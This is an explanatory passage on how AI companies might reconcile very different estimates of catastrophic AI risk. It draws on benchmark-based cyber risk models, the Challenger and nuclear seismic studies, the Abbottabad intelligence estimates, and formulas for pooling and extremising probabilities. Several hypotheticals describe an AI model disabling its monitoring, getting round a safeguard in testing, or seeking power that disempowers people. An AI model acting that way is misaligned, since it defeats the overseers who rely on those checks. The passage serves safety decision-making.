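The team first estimated the damage with little or no use of AI, drawing on records of past attacks, case studies and expert review. Experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. The team can then use a new system's test score to estimate the damage. In an invented example, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success, causing $20 million in total. If a better AI system raises attempts to 30 and the success rate to 10%, the total triples to $60 million. Two people who disagree about the $60 million can check whether they disagree about the number of attempts or the success rate.

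Nine cybersecurity experts worked through one of the nine risk models in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their answers varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder. For the other risk models, the team used language models to simulate experts. On the scenario both groups judged, the simulated experts predicted less total risk than the humans and were less uncertain, so they may not be a safe substitute where the stakes are highest.

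In seven of the nine models, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI systems at the time than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish the numbers so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree, which was also Carlsmith's purpose. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method, and *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) addresses the link between test scores and risk.

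The method is much harder to apply to extinction. Cyber attacks happen every day, so the modellers have a starting level of damage to multiply. Human extinction has no such record, so there is no starting number. Capability tests also don't address the teams' disagreement in the four-step example. The tests show what an AI system can do, but the teams already agree that someone will build highly capable AI. They disagree about its goals and whether people could correct them. The largest part of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters concerns whether power-seeking that had already cost a trillion dollars would go on to disempower everyone, which no test of a present model measures.

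Behavioural tests could inform the second step, whether an AI system has unintended goals. Suppose both teams agree in advance that a certain result, such as a model repeatedly trying to disable its monitoring, would be four times as likely if the model had such goals. If the result occurs, the safety team's estimate for this step rises from 0.6 to 0.86 and the capabilities team's rises from 0.2 to 0.5. With the other steps unchanged, their totals become 34.7% and 4.5%, and the ratio between them falls from 13.5 to 7.7. A reassuring result of the same strength would lower the totals to 11% and 0.5% but raise the ratio to 21.

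## Cases from spaceflight, nuclear safety and intelligence

Organisations in other fields have had to act on expert estimates that were at least as far apart, in odds, as 1% and 20%. The three cases below are an accident, a dispute over nuclear plants and a president's decision. Each left a public record of who gave which figure and why.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and NASA's management the very low ones. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle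 every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The best documented of the high estimates came from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Some of those failures came from design errors in new rockets, so Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for mature ones. He thought careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

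NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They said crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that success was nearly certain or that it ought to be. He also asked why the engineers' judgement differed so much from management's if management relied on engineering judgement.

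The estimates for the shuttle's main engines don't divide neatly between engineers and managers.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of mission failure from the main engines |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers estimated the risk to be ten times higher than management did, and Marshall's engineers put it over thirty times higher than Rocketdyne's did. Rocketdyne's engineers may have given a lower figure than Marshall's out of loyalty to their own engine, but they may also have known of improvements that others had missed.

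Feynman made his own rough estimate from the test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that at least one new kind of failure would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, which gives a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. A shuttle has three engines but can abort safely on two, so he took 1 in 500 as the minimum for the whole shuttle, before adding the risk from known faults.

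He describes no attempt to reconcile the figures before the accident. In his view, either management exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding, or it believed its figure and hardly communicated with its engineers. An AI company would need to know which explanation applied to its own teams, because better communication would only help with the second.

Some of the disagreement was about what the evidence meant. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints on earlier flights. On one flight the erosion went a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". But the designers had intended no erosion, so Feynman took it as a warning that nobody understood the joint. Two AI teams could disagree in the same way about a model that gets round a safeguard during a test but does no harm. One might count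 it as a safe outcome and the other as a sign that the safeguard doesn't work as designed.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger and Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68. If every flight had a 1 in 100 chance of loss, the chance of losing two or more would be 39%. If the chance per flight were 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more would be about one in a million.

Before Challenger, the flight record was weak evidence for choosing between the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight and management's estimate of 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.99^24, or 79%, on the engineers' estimate and almost 100% on management's, so the first 24 flights favoured management's estimate by a factor of only about 1.3. The loss on the 25th flight favoured the engineers' estimate by a factor of 1,000. Several years without an AI catastrophe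 are similarly weak evidence for a capabilities team's low estimate, and if extinction proved that estimate wrong, nobody would be left to learn from it.

Later studies suggest that the engineers may have been too optimistic as well. According to The New York Times (2005), NASA's estimate of the danger rose after the loss of Columbia because its staff understood the craft better. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA analysts used their latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at earlier points in the programme. They concluded that the shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight in 1981, according to collectSPACE. If the risk at the end was around 1 in 100, the first crew faced a risk of about 1 in 10.

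The failure records that Ullian counted already existed at the time of the 1 in 100,000 estimate and made it very hard to believe. John Shannon, the shuttle programme manager, said of the true risk that "there was no way to know at the time", which is fair for the exact figure.

No AI company has a record like Ullian's from which to estimate existential risk. Companies can count smaller failures, such as how often a monitoring system misses a forbidden action, but they have no tested way to convert that rate into a probability of extinction. Challenger is also poor evidence that the more worried group is usually right, because people remember the case for the explosion. If worried engineers elsewhere predicted a disaster that never came, a presidential commission probably didn't investigate their figures.

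NASA's practices are easier for an AI company to borrow than its numbers. Feynman praised the independent group that checked the shuttle's flight software, which tested the programs as a critical customer would and treated every late error as serious. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* concludes that some launch criteria should be impossible to waive. An AI company could similarly decide before a test which results would stop a release, so that nobody can later redefine a failure as a safety margin.

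### Earthquakes and nuclear plants

In the late 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered most of the same sites. Each study estimated the yearly chance that the ground at a site would shake harder than a given level.

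The two studies were meant to measure the same hazard, and their median estimates were close. DOE (1992), a US Department of Energy standard, uses a factor of 1.2 for the difference between the medians. But *Imperfect science* (1997) reports that the mean estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more at several sites.

A few extreme answers can cause this pattern. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000. The mean is

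(4 × 0.00001 + 0.001) / 5 = 0.000208

or about 1 in 4,800. The fifth expert supplies 96% of it, and without that answer the mean would fall by a factor of about 20.

Livermore's panel included someone like this, its fifth ground-motion expert (AE5). DOE notes that AE5's model of how shaking weakens with distance could dominate the upper end of the results. EPRI had avoided such extremes by holding a workshop and then choosing only three models, which may have made its range too narrow. So Livermore's means may have been too high and EPRI's too low, and removing AE5 would not necessarily have given the right answer.

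The studies also combined opinions differently. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) explains that Livermore questioned its experts individually and merged their answers. EPRI put its geoscientists into teams to assess the sources of earthquakes and took one set of judgements from each team. Inputs and procedures both contributed to the gap, but several years of comparison produced no fully satisfactory account of how much each contributed.

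In the meantime, the Department of Energy still needed an estimate to use. *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard* proposed relying mainly on the medians, because they were the stable part of both studies, and adding an allowance for uncertainty. The allowance matters because a stable median isn't necessarily the right figure for a safety decision. In the example above, the median would stay the same if the fifth expert said 1 in 10, however good that expert's reasons were.

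In 1993 the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, made up of Budnitz and his colleagues. Some of those involved wanted the committee to resolve the differences between the two studies, but it declined to rule on which was correct and instead wrote guidance for future studies. It had concluded that many of the worst pitfalls came from how people ran the studies rather than from the geology.

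Its main change was to the goal. In *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (1998), a shorter account of their work, the committee's members distinguish four things that experts might agree on:

- the same model, or the same value for an unknown quantity
- the same probability distribution for that quantity
- a combined distribution that represents the panel
- a combined distribution that represents the whole informed scientific community

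The committee asked experts to agree only on a distribution that represents the views of their community. Experts who disagree about earthquakes can often agree about what other informed experts think. Similarly, two AI teams that put the risk at 1% and 20% could both accept, without changing their own estimates, that about half of the published AI researchers who answered the 2024 AI Impacts survey put it at 10% or more.

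For the most contentious questions, the committee recommended a small team of two or three people to run the discussion and take responsibility for the combined result. Each expert acts as an evaluator who weighs all the models rather than advocating one. Supporters of a particular model can come in to defend it, but they don't evaluate it. The experts first state their own views and then, separately, estimate what the community thinks. During the discussion, listeners have to restate a colleague's reasoning to that colleague's satisfaction before anyone treats it as understood. Once the organisers have made sure that all the experts know the same evidence, they aim to give them equal weight.

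The committee also proposed a way to handle outliers. One earlier study had included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity would strike throughout the north-eastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give that view a fifth of the total weight. If the panel agreed that only one specialist in a hundred would accept it, Budnitz and colleagues would give it a weight of one in a hundred. In the invented example, this change would lower the mean from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000.

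An AI company should be careful with this remedy. The right weight depends on which hundred specialists the panel imagines, and AI safety leaders gave a much higher median estimate than published AI researchers did. The committee also counts someone as an outlier only if the other experts find the supporting data and reasoning inadequate, so a panel drawn mostly from the capabilities team could dismiss a sound warning on those grounds. A whole community can also be wrong, as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament were about the speed of AI progress.

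A National Academies panel reviewed the committee's report and thought its most important message was that careful choice of experts and skilful facilitation improve the result. The committee tried its method in a workshop, and others later used it to estimate volcanic hazard at a site in Nevada. Those uses show that experts who disagree can work this way, but not that their estimates are accurate, because checking them would take 100,000 years.

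In one respect, the two earthquake studies resemble a company's safety and capabilities teams more closely than the shuttle case does, because both sets of experts were estimating a rare event from incomplete evidence. But seismologists could extrapolate from thousands of small earthquakes to large ones, although the results were uncertain because large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern states. Small AI accidents may not allow even an uncertain extrapolation to an AI takeover.

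### The compound in Abbottabad

In spring 2011, American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the estimates that published accounts say President Obama heard that March.

| Source | Probability that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team on the search | 95% |
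| Most people at the meeting | About 80% |
| Michael Morell, deputy director of intelligence | 60% |
| "Red Team" assigned to challenge the evidence | 30% or 40%, depending on the account |

In odds, 95% is 19 to 1 and 40% is 2 to 3, which differ by a factor of about 28. The odds for 1% and 20% differ by a factor of about 25.

Obama complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the chances were about 50/50. The simple average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser think he may have leaned towards caution or, like many people faced with a complicated question, defaulted to 50/50. Friedman told WUSF (2014) that the president had in effect given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

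The Red Team's estimate was less credible because its members had been told to be sceptical. The other three estimates average 78%. Likewise, a company that asks its safety team to argue for the worst case should not average that estimate with the capabilities team's sincere one. The company can ask the safety team separately what it believes, although experiments with assigned roles suggest that some of the bias would remain.

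Missing information doesn't seem to explain the rest of the spread. Morell said everyone had the same intelligence and people differed because of their past experience. He had taken part in the debate over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction nine years earlier, which had made him wary of drawing conclusions from partial evidence. More of the same documents would probably not have raised his estimate to 95%.

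### Probability and confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser blame much of the president's confusion on mixing up probability, which is how likely it was that bin Laden was in the compound, with confidence, which is how good the basis for that estimate was. The advisers expressed both at once by offering a range of probabilities. Friedman and Zeckhauser later observed in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2018) that analysts and decision makers often struggle even to define confidence.

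They argue that a range is equivalent to a single number for a decision that has to be made now. Suppose 40% of the marbles in one urn and 80% in another are red, and you draw a marble from one of the urns at random. Your chance of drawing red is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. Someone who thinks 40% and 80% are equally plausible estimates should therefore act as if the probability were 60%. If 80% seems twice as plausible as 40%, the figure is about 67%.

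This argument must be applied carefully when the probabilities are very small. An engineer might say that the risk of an AI catastrophe is "between 0.01% and 10%". If she thinks every value in the range is equally plausible, her single figure is about 5%. If she spreads her belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 0.01% to 0.1% is as plausible as 0.1% to 1% or 1% to 10%, it is about 1.4%. She has a single figure in either case, but nobody can work it out from the range alone.

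Friedman and Zeckhauser advise giving one probability and then saying how much new evidence might change it, which they call the estimate's responsiveness. They imagine three reports to the president, each starting from 70%.

| Prospect of new evidence | Possible estimates at the end of the month |
|---|---|
| None expected | Equal chances of 60%, 70% and 80% |
| Some expected | 5% chance of 0%, 20% chance of 50%, 75% chance of 80% |
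| Possibly decisive | 15% chance of 0%, 50% chance of 70%, 35% chance of 100% |

A president has the strongest reason to wait when decisive evidence may arrive, and little reason otherwise. The possible estimates in every row must average 70%, because someone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now.

A company can use this rule to check its staff's answers. Suppose an engineer puts the risk at 1% but sees a one in five chance that next year's safety tests will persuade her it is 20%. That possibility alone contributes 0.2 × 20% = 4%, so her present estimate can't be 1%. Either she should raise it, or she doesn't really expect the tests to change her mind that much.

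Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that analysts combine their estimates before anyone briefs the decision maker, weighting each by its credibility. They suggest that this could be one person's only job, with others doing the analysis. They call the approach objective but accept that any way of judging experts' credibility will be subjective and contentious. In an AI company, the safety and capabilities teams may well disagree about credibility more than about anything else. Analysts who know that their estimates will be averaged also have a reason to exaggerate, and Friedman and Zeckhauser mention that the CIA team leader's 95% estimate may have been a strategic move. They reply that such biases already exist and that colleagues are better placed than a president to spot them.

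In May 2011 American forces raided the compound and found bin Laden there. Finding him there was only about 2.4 times as likely under the team leader's estimate of 95% as under the Red Team's 40%, so it is weak evidence of who judged the intelligence better. It also doesn't show that the president's advisers presented their estimates well, since a confusing discussion can still lead to a good decision.

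The intelligence analysts were closer to AI forecasters than NASA's engineers were, because they had no record of bin Laden's earlier hiding places from which to calculate a failure rate. But they were estimating whether bin Laden was in the compound at the time, which a raid could settle, whereas an AI catastrophe lies in the future and depends partly on what the company does next. The closest equivalent to the bin Laden question inside an AI company is a question about an existing model, such as whether it would try to disable its monitoring if it had the chance, which a test could settle within weeks. Intelligence agencies also make many judgements that events soon confirm or refute, so they could build up a record of each analyst's accuracy.

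## The mathematics of combining estimates

Two teams can share all their evidence and still disagree, since Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to people who distrust each other or start from different priors. A company may still want one figure, for example to decide how much to spend on a safeguard. It can get one by pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities with a formula. If one team estimates 1% and the other 20%, the usual formulas give results from about 1% to 10.5%.

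### Three formulas

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities. If each person i gives probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability P is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The logarithmic pool takes the weighted mean of the log-odds and turns the result back into a probability:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) + …

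With equal weights, the teams' log-odds of −4.60 and −1.39 average −2.99, or odds of about 0.050 and a probability of 4.8%. With an even number of answers, the median is the midpoint of the middle two.

A company could also weight by headcount. Suppose 80 capabilities staff all say 1% and 20 safety staff all say 20%.

| Method | Equal weight for each team | Equal weight for each person |
|---|---|---|
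| Linear pool | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| Median | 10.5% | 1% |

The two 4.8% figures match by coincidence. The median of the 100 individual answers would stay at 1% even if all the safety staff changed their answers to 90%.

When every estimate is below 50%, the logarithmic pool is never higher than the linear pool, so a safety team could reasonably object if the capabilities team chose the formula after seeing the estimates.

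### What each formula assumes

The linear pool suits a manager who thinks one team is right but can't tell which. Her probability of catastrophe is then

P(capabilities team is right) × 1% + P(safety team is right) × 20%

which is 10.5% if she finds the teams equally credible. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool on these grounds. Its critics object that it nearly ignores very low estimates. If the capabilities team lowered its figure from 1% to one in a million, the linear pool would fall only from 10.5% to 10%, while the logarithmic pool would fall from 4.8% to 0.05%. For this manager, the small change is correct. As long as there is an even chance that the safety team is right, the risk is at least 10%, however confident the other team becomes.

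The logarithmic pool averages evidence. Log-odds measure the strength of evidence, so *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the pooled figure as the view of a hypothetical expert whose evidence was as strong as the average of everyone's. That is reasonable if the teams studied much the same material and each made some errors in reading it. If they studied separate material, their evidence should add up instead. For two teams that began with the same prior and then saw independent evidence, the right answer is

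combined odds = (first team's odds × second team's odds) / prior odds

The result depends heavily on where the teams started.

| Shared prior | Combined probability from 1% and 20% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 72% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 5% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.25% |

If both teams started at 0.1%, each has since seen evidence that raised its estimate, and their combined estimate should be far higher than either team's own. If they started at 1%, the capabilities team has learned nothing on balance, so the combined estimate should be the safety team's 20%. The teams report the same two figures in every case, so a formula that uses only those figures gives the same answer each time.

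Both pools can also be defended without knowing how the teams reached their figures. Suppose the manager would otherwise toss a coin to choose which team's estimate to report. Under the Brier score, reporting 10.5% improves on her average result from the coin toss by 0.009, whether or not the catastrophe happens. Under the logarithmic score, where the penalty is −ln of the probability she gave to what happened, reporting 4.8% improves on it by 0.068 either way. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) generalises this by matching each proper scoring rule with the pool that gives the largest guaranteed improvement. Forecasts of 0.01% and 1% can get very different logarithmic scores but always get similar Brier scores, so a company that cares about that difference has a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool.

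### Evidence that arrives later

Suppose both teams consider a test result ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. The company can update the two teams' estimates and then pool them, or pool first and update the pooled figure.

| Order | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Update, then pool | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| Pool, then update | 54.0% | 33.4% |

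The logarithmic pool gives the same answer in either order because the result adds ln 10 to each team's log-odds. The weights sum to 1, so the weighted mean also rises by ln 10. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calls logarithmic pooling the most natural method that has it. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) confirms that the weights have to sum to 1. If they summed to 1.5, the pool would count all new evidence one and a half times.

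The linear pool's two answers differ because updating only the estimates before pooling leaves out the test's evidence about which team is right. The result is about 2.6 times as likely under the safety team's estimate of 20% as under the other team's estimate of 1%. A manager who was unsure which team was right should therefore raise the safety team's weight from 50% to 72%. With those weights, the updated estimates of 9.2% and 71.4% pool to 54.0%, the same as pooling first. So the linear pool is also consistent, provided the company updates the weights along with the estimates.

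The logarithmic pool gives too little weight to evidence that only one team has. If the safety team alone saw the result, its estimate would rise to 71.4%, but the pool would reach only 13.7%, because half the weight would still be on the capabilities team, which hasn't seen it. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) discusses multiplicative pooling, a method studied by Dietrich and List that gives private evidence its full effect. In its simplest form, it multiplies the teams' odds together, so estimates of 1% and 20% combine to give 0.25%, as in the last row of the table of priors. Dietrich and List consider the assumption behind that form plausible only if people share no background information, and two teams in one company share a great deal. Showing the result to both teams before pooling is safer.

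### Splitting the catastrophe, and answers of zero

Suppose the capabilities team gives 0.5% each to extinction and to permanent disempowerment without extinction, and the safety team gives them 2% and 18%. The teams' totals are then 1% and 20%. The linear pools for the two outcomes are 1.25% and 9.25%, which add up to 10.5%, the same as the linear pool of the totals. The logarithmic pools for the two outcomes are 1.0% and 3.2%, which add up to 4.2%, but the logarithmic pool of the totals is 4.8%. With logarithmic pooling, the company's overall figure would therefore depend on whether the teams estimated the two outcomes separately or together.

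According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula for pooling probabilities can be consistent both when people split an event into smaller ones and when they update on evidence, except copying one expert's answers, which isn't really pooling. Some statisticians don't think this matters, because a pooled probability is nobody's belief and needn't behave like one. It does matter to a company that intends to treat the pooled figure as its own belief, so it should at least pool the same list of outcomes every time.

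An answer of 0% is a more serious problem. Its log-odds are minus infinity, so the average is also minus infinity, however many finite values are included. If one person in a company of 1,000 answers 0% and everyone else answers 20%, the logarithmic pool is 0%. Some researchers answered 0% to the general question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so the logarithmic pool of the answers to that question is also 0%.

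The usual remedy is to replace each zero with a small number, but the result can then depend heavily on which number is chosen. If the capabilities team had said 0% and the company replaced it with 0.1%, the logarithmic pool with the safety team's 20% would be 1.6%. If the company chose one in a million, it would be 0.05%. It would be better to ask people who answer zero which small number they mean. The linear pool can use zeros as they are, but one high answer can dominate it, as the fifth ground-motion expert's did in the Livermore earthquake study.

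### Extremising

Extremising moves a pooled probability further from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than 1. A factor of 1.5 moves the pooled estimate from 4.8% (log-odds of −2.99) to 1.1% (log-odds of −4.49).

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* why moving a combined forecast closer to 0% or 100% can improve it. First, a forecaster who should say 99% can't be more than one point too high but can be far too low, so random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean towards the middle. Second, people give less extreme probabilities because they know they are missing information. If ten people each say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons could be much more confident than any of them.

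How far to extremise depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) imagine drawing a coin at random from a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. A forecaster who sees the coin land heads once should put the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. If two forecasters saw the same flip, their combined estimate should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips of that coin, both heads, it should be 4/5. They conclude that a simple average works for close collaborators, but that the combined estimate should be more extreme when forecasters have studied separate sources.

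Extremising is therefore justified when forecasters hold different evidence and have each moved their estimates towards a known starting point, or when the same group's pooled forecasts have not been extreme enough in the past. For AI risk, the starting point is hard to identify. Baron and colleagues assume that people who lack information move their estimates towards 50%, but an engineer whose prior is 1% would move towards 1%.

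A more general formula extremises away from a chosen baseline:

new log-odds = baseline log-odds + factor × (mean log-odds − baseline log-odds)

Extremising the equal-weight logarithmic pool of 4.8% by a factor of 1.5 gives 1.1% if the baseline is 50%, 4.7% if it is 5%, and 10.1% if it is 1%. The baseline therefore determines whether extremising raises or lowers the estimate, and nobody has a record of past cases from which to choose it.

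The size of the factor also makes a large difference when probabilities are near zero. In a forecasting tournament on international events, Baron and colleagues found that the best factor for the mean forecast was 2.43 among people who rated themselves as more expert on a question and 3.08 among the rest. Applying those factors to the linear pool of 10.5% would give 0.5% and 0.1%, both below the more optimistic team's own estimate. The researchers later found cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

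### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Extremising has a good record on ordinary questions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a method that averages log-odds and then extremises the result. It beat several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The best extremising factor in their data lay somewhere between about 1.2 and 3.9.

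A larger test comes from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for 899 of the site's yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The methods in the first column of scores gave recent forecasts more weight.

| Method | Recent forecasts weighted more | All forecasts weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.138 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
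| Mean of log-odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Log-odds extremised away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| Log-odds extremised away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.120 |

The logarithmic pool did better than the linear pool, and extremising helped further. But giving recent forecasts more weight improved every method by more than switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool did. The two extremised rows also benefited from hindsight. The 50% row used the extremising factors that worked best on these same questions, about 1.5, and the 36% in the other row is the share of these questions that turned out "yes".

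The advantage may also be shrinking. On 330 more recent questions, the logarithmic pool scored 0.090, the median 0.091 and the linear pool 0.094. Metaculus forecasters used to be underconfident, which extremising corrects, but they have since become better calibrated.

These results provide little evidence about an event as unlikely as extinction may be. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the project's tournament organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* mentions that Metaculus accepted forecasts only in steps of one percentage point, up to 99%. A forecaster there couldn't have distinguished 0.01% from 0.5%, and the choice of formula matters most for probabilities in that range.

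Letting forecasters give finer-grained probabilities wouldn't help much. When an event doesn't happen, the Brier scores for forecasts of 1% and 0.01% differ by only 0.0001. To find out which forecast is right, researchers would need hundreds of similar questions, enough for a few 1% events to occur, and no such set exists for extinction.

### Weighting people by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which sets experts' weights by testing them first. Each expert answers test questions about quantities whose true values the organiser knows and the expert doesn't. For each quantity, the expert gives three values, which the truth should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

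The calibration score compares these claims with the true values. Out of 20 true values, about one should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest value, nine between the lowest and middle values, nine between the middle and highest, and one above the highest. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least as far from this pattern by chance. An expert whose counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1 scores 1. An overconfident expert whose counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores about 0.006.

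The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because a well-calibrated expert can still be too vague to be useful. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off. The organiser uses these weights in a linear pool. In the example, the overconfident expert would get only about 1% of the weight, even with twice the other expert's information score.

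To use the model on AI risk, a company would need suitable test questions, such as how many attempts out of 1,000 will get past a safeguard, or how much computing time a training run will need. But questions about safeguards would probably favour the safety team, and questions about training the capabilities team. The linear pool would be 2.9% if the questions gave the capabilities team 90% of the weight and 18.1% if they gave the safety team 90%, so the teams would have to argue about the test questions instead of the risk.

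A good score on either set may also be no guide to accuracy about extinction, since short-run accuracy had no visible relation to long-run estimates in FRI's tournament. Questions with longer horizons might be more relevant, but they take too long to resolve. *Long range subjective probability* used forecasts about national borders and nuclear weapons that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, and the last of them became resolvable only in 2022.

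Giving most of the weight to a few top scorers can make the combined estimate less accurate, even on ordinary questions. In an analysis of Metaculus data, *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* finds that a small group of the best forecasters almost always did worse on average than the whole crowd. Groups of five never beat the remaining forecasters on average. Groups of at least 20 reliably beat them, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. A company's safety team may have fewer than 20 people.

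### Fifty colleagues who read the same memos

A headcount treats each person as a separate source of information. If fifty colleagues formed their views from the same memos, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the average correlation between two people's errors, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. If people are otherwise equally accurate, the average of N estimates is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

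N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | Fifty people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 independent estimates |
| 0.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

If the errors in colleagues' estimates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of those estimates is no more accurate than averaging estimates from two independent people. Survey reports often give a margin of error that shrinks as more people answer, but that margin measures how precisely the survey captured opinion, not how close the opinion is to the truth.

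Correlated errors also make headcount a poor basis for weighting. Suppose errors within each team have a correlation of 0.5 and the two teams' errors are unrelated. The 80 capabilities staff are then equivalent to 1.98 independent estimators and the 20 safety staff to 1.90, so the teams should get almost equal weight. This gives a linear pool of 10.3%, compared with 4.8% when weighting by headcount. If errors were more correlated within the larger team than within the smaller one, the larger team could even deserve less weight.

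The same expression appears in the model of Satopää and colleagues, where ρ is the share of information that any two forecasters have in common. If the group's information settles only a small part of the question, the expression is roughly the factor by which to extremise. For fifty people who share 80% of their information, this factor is about 1.2, so there is little reason to extremise.

A company can't measure these correlations for extinction, but it can estimate them on questions whose answers become known, by checking whether colleagues' forecasts miss in the same direction. It can also ask people which documents and colleagues most influenced their estimates. If most of a team names the same memo, the company learns more by examining the memo than by polling ten more people who have read it.

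### When to report a range instead

Some estimates shouldn't be pooled, such as estimates of different events or a worst case that one team was asked to argue. If the teams have evidence they haven't shared with each other, the table of priors shows how far the right answer could be from any average.

A pooled figure can also mislead when both teams answered the same question sincerely. An estimate of 10.5% sounds like moderate concern, but it may be a view that nobody in the company holds. The company can instead report the range from 1% to 20% and give the reasons for each end. This range only describes opinions, so the true risk may lie outside it.

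People can update and use a range without turning it into a single number. After the test result that is ten times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, the range of 1% to 20% becomes 9% to 71%. To make a decision, the company can check whether both ends of the range lead to the same choice. It can do this for the earlier safeguard, which cuts the total risk by a tenth, with each percentage point removed worth $1 billion.

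| Estimate used | Value of the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Capabilities team, 1% | $100 million |
| Extremised pool, 1.1% | $110 million |
| Logarithmic pool, 4.8% | $480 million |
| Linear pool, 10.5% | $1.05 billion |
| Safety team, 20% | $2 billion |

The company needs a pooled estimate only if the safeguard costs between $100 million and $2 billion. At $700 million, buying it is worthwhile under the linear pool but not under the logarithmic pool, so reporting only one result would let the choice of formula determine the decision.

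As Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument about single numbers implies, a range can't settle the $700 million case either, so the manager has to choose. She might buy the safeguard because she would rather overspend than leave a 20% risk in place, or she might judge one team more credible. If she values risk as the company does, buying the safeguard implies that she puts the risk at 7% or more. She can record that as her own judgement, beside the teams' estimates of 1% and 20%.

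## A procedure for eliciting and reconciling two teams' estimates

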